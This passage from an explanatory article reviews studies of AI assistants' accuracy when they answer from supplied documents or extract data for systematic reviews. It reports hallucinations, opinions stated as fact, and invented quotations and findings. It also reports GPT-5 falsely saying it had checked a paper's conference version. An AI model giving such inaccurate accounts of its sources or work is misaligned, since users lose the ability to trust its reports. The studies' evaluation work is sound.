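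Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, counted the unsupported claims in NotebookLM's answers and compared them with those of two general assistants. They collected 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They then asked five questions that a journalist might ask, from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a request for specific testimony with page numbers.

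Each assistant answered the questions with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT's project feature accepted only 100. This produced 40 responses in July and August 2025. One researcher checked every sentence and rated each hallucination as mild, moderate or alarming.

| Assistant | Responses | Responses with a hallucination | Average number in those responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 |
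| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 |

The study's text gives 4 of 10 for Gemini and 6 of 15 for ChatGPT, but ChatGPT had only 10 responses, so the two counts are probably swapped, and the table corrects them. The corrected counts imply 36 hallucinations in total, which fits the statement that the 5 alarming ones made up 14%.

The sample is too small to show that NotebookLM is more reliable. If all three assistants were equally likely to hallucinate, a gap at least as large as the one observed (2 of 15 responses for NotebookLM, 10 of 25 for the other two combined) would occur about 15% of the time. Hagar and colleagues present their findings as directional, but they also conclude that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt, and 40 responses are too few to establish that.

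The researchers attribute NotebookLM's lower rate to retrieval combined with explicit citations. However, the study compared whole products, so the difference could also come from the underlying models or their instructions. ChatGPT also used retrieval, while Gemini received all the documents directly, about 923,000 tokens for the largest collection. The products differed most clearly on a question that required comparing a Supreme Court decision with a *Washington Post* article. ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated on it at every collection size, while NotebookLM handled it more reliably.

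### Overconfident interpretation

Hagar and colleagues found that most of the errors were unsupported interpretations rather than invented names or numbers. The assistants often described documents in ways the text didn't justify, such as calling an article "written for a general audience". They also stated opinions as facts, writing that TikTok was dangerous when the source was a senator giving that view at a hearing.

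There were exceptions. Several hallucinations contained made-up quotations, and one ChatGPT answer presented a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim that appears nowhere in the document it cited. Users therefore still need to check quotations and facts.

Interpretive errors are harder to notice because the citation may lead to a real passage with nearly the same words. For example, "may help" in a passage about the blood test could become "helps" in the answer.

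### Extracting data for systematic reviews

In a systematic review, researchers gather all the studies on a question and record the same details from each one in a table. Filling in this table leaves an assistant less room for interpretation than answering a journalist's question does. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, tested Elicit, a research assistant that fills in such tables from uploaded papers. They compared its entries for 20 randomized trials with summaries that one trained reviewer had written and another had checked.

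"Partly equal" in the table means Elicit gave some of the same information but left out something important. "More" means it added correct information the reviewers had omitted.

| Field | More | Equal | Partly equal | Different or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study objectives | 3 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Sample characteristics | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Number of participants | 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Study design | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
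| Intervention | 1 | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| Outcome measured | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Effects of the intervention | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

Only 6 of the 140 entries were different or wrong. But for the effects of the intervention, usually the main reason to read a trial, Elicit left out something important in 19 of 20 cases. Some of these gaps may reflect different choices about what to include, because the human summaries were written for a nursing website, not to test Elicit. The test was also done in August and September 2024, when Elicit couldn't read figures. Elicit has since added a feature for extracting data from tables.

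Two other comparisons found error rates of about 5%. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, compared Elicit and ChatGPT with a reference that two people had prepared. Precision, recall and F1 were between 88.8% and 92.2%, and seven invented entries made up 4% of the data. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports 92.4% agreement with human reviewers and errors in 5.2% of the extracted data. At those rates, a table of 280 entries (forty trials with seven fields each) would have 11 to 15 that were invented or wrong.

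Studies disagree about whether wrong entries or missing ones are the bigger problem. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025) had models extract nine explicitly stated details from 112 sources. The models gave wrong data more often than they marked a reported detail as missing. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched people's answers 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.41. Most of the details were reported, so a model could reach fairly high agreement by chance.

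Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, tested extraction for meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of several studies. The models made mostly correct entries but left out a lot. Prompts customized for the task raised recall by up to 15%. The disagreement may arise because a model tends to guess when a fixed table has an empty field, but can stop too early when asked for all of a study's results.

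Review teams also use NotebookLM to extract data from articles. *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, a 2026 review, checked every field NotebookLM had extracted against the original articles and found few discrepancies, mostly minor ones in numbers. This result differs from that of the TikTok study, probably because filling in a table of study characteristics requires little interpretation.

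These results should be read with some caution. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* points out that most earlier evaluations used a single model, a small dataset or a single run, and that several let models grade their own output. In addition, the trials Bianchi and colleagues used were published between 2016 and 2021, so a model could have learned some of their results in training.

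### PaperAsk: giving a chatbot a link

Many people give a chatbot a paper's title or a link instead of uploading the paper. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PaperAsk* by typing 840 requests into the ordinary chat interfaces of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. People checked every response. Some requests were for references or for papers on a topic, a problem familiar from OpenScholar, and others were about the contents of particular papers.

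For each of 140 papers, the researchers asked for five items: the last sentence of the introduction, the number of figures, the number of tables, a figure caption and a table caption. A response failed if any item was wrong. GPT-5 failed on 73% of the papers and Gemini on 91%, but these rates overstate how often individual items were wrong. If the items were equally difficult and the errors independent, GPT-5 would have got about 77% of the items right.

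The items varied in difficulty. The most common error was quoting the abstract instead of the introduction, while counting figures and tables went better. Some captions came from other web pages, such as a blog post that paraphrased the original.

In one request, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5 about the tables in the conference version of "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. That version has three tables. GPT-5 replied that it had checked that version and found four, and it quoted the caption of the fourth, which comes from a longer version of the paper. GPT-5 could have found the caption online or recalled it from training, but either way it answered from the wrong source.

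Wu and colleagues also tested whether models could judge if a paper supported a claim. They gave the models three claims at a time, each with a link to a paper, and counted a response as a failure if any of the three verdicts was wrong. They then repeated the test through the API, supplying the papers' full text.

| Model | Failures in the chat interface, with links | Failures with the full text |
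|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 3% |

The chat versions tended to read the abstract first and stop if it seemed to answer the question. They also retrieved many pages besides the linked papers. The claims were about a paper's main subject, such as whether it proposed a scaling law for a certain kind of model, so the low failure rates with the full text don't mean that models rarely misread papers.

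Asking about more papers at once made the chat results much worse. With ten claims, GPT-5 failed 72% of the time. If each claim had been as likely to go wrong as in the groups of three, and the errors were independent, it would have failed about 35% of the time. The larger groups must therefore have made the individual verdicts less reliable.

A further experiment suggests that the chat product was a bigger problem than the model. Wu and colleagues repeated the five-item task through the developers' interface, where GPT-5 could search and open pages over several steps. It got every item right for 88% to 92% of papers, compared with 27% in the chat interface, but took three to five times as long. These products are more than a year old and may work differently today. An advantage of NotebookLM's design is that the user uploads the paper, so the assistant doesn't have to find it.

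### When the text doesn't reach the model

An upload can still be incomplete. Users can see when NotebookLM rejects a copy-protected PDF, but other losses are easier to overlook. According to Google, importing a web page brings in only its text, so a paper added from a publisher's website arrives without its figures unless the link leads to a PDF. Google Docs lose their footnotes and comments. If a user loses access to a file in Google Drive, it still counts towards the notebook's limit, but the chat no longer uses it.

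Users have reported other failures on Google's developer forum. In *Gemini Pro no longer able to use NotebookLM notebooks as a source*, one user says that after they attached a notebook to a Gemini chat, Gemini gave generic answers, as if the notebook weren't there. The same sources worked inside NotebookLM. This is a real-world version of OpenAI's test with missing charts. In *Critical Regression*, another user complains that after an update in February 2026, the system responded to questions in Vietnamese by favoring Vietnamese sources and skipping more relevant English ones. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common the problems are.

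Broken PDF text can also make an answer incomplete without any sign of it. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) used a language model to extract details of how studies compared AI judges with people. In a sample of 90 papers, human annotators found an average of 13.86 data points per paper, while the model found 4.31. The researchers traced the difference to the PDF conversion, which had lost most of the tables. The model still agreed with people 88.9% of the time on whether a paper made such a comparison at all, because the conversion usually preserved sentences in the main text. A user who asked only general questions might therefore not notice that the tables were missing.

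One precaution is to ask first for something that appears only deep in the paper, such as the last row of a table, and compare the reply with the PDF.

Without such a check, it can be hard to work out afterwards what went wrong. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April for a summary of a paper he had co-written. According to Claude's summary, the paper proved that poetry improves memory by 27%. The study had used poetry workshops to learn what two community groups thought about environmental change. It didn't measure memory, and the 27% figure doesn't appear in the paper. The summary also gave the wrong year of publication.

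Illingworth doesn't say whether he gave Claude the paper's text. If he did, Claude contradicted a document it had received. If he gave only the title, Claude may have been guessing, like the models in *FrontierOR* that had to describe papers from their titles. His account shows that a summary can be badly wrong about a real paper, but it isn't evidence of how well Claude follows a paper it has been given.

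### Who opens the citations?

NotebookLM's citations help users catch errors only if users open them. Google's help pages explain how to open citations but give no figures on how many people do. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking one figure takes about two minutes, and that reading the surrounding text takes perhaps ten. At that rate, checking an answer with ten citations would take about 20 minutes, or 100 with the surrounding text. The longer check is more likely to catch an opinion that the assistant has presented as fact.

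Spot checks save time but miss many errors. If one of ten citations doesn't support its claim and a user opens two at random, the user has an 80% chance of missing the bad one. Illingworth also worries that people look for mistakes less as the tools make fewer of them.

For *Mental health, social determinants and One Health in skin neglected tropical diseases*, a 2026 review, the researchers instructed NotebookLM to give word-for-word quotations beside its summaries. They also read the papers in full and checked both the summaries and the quotations.

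To reduce the work, Helms Andersen and colleagues propose that one person and one AI tool extract the data separately and a second person compare the results. The second person can then concentrate on the entries that differ, but the comparison won't reveal a mistake if the first person and the tool both make it.
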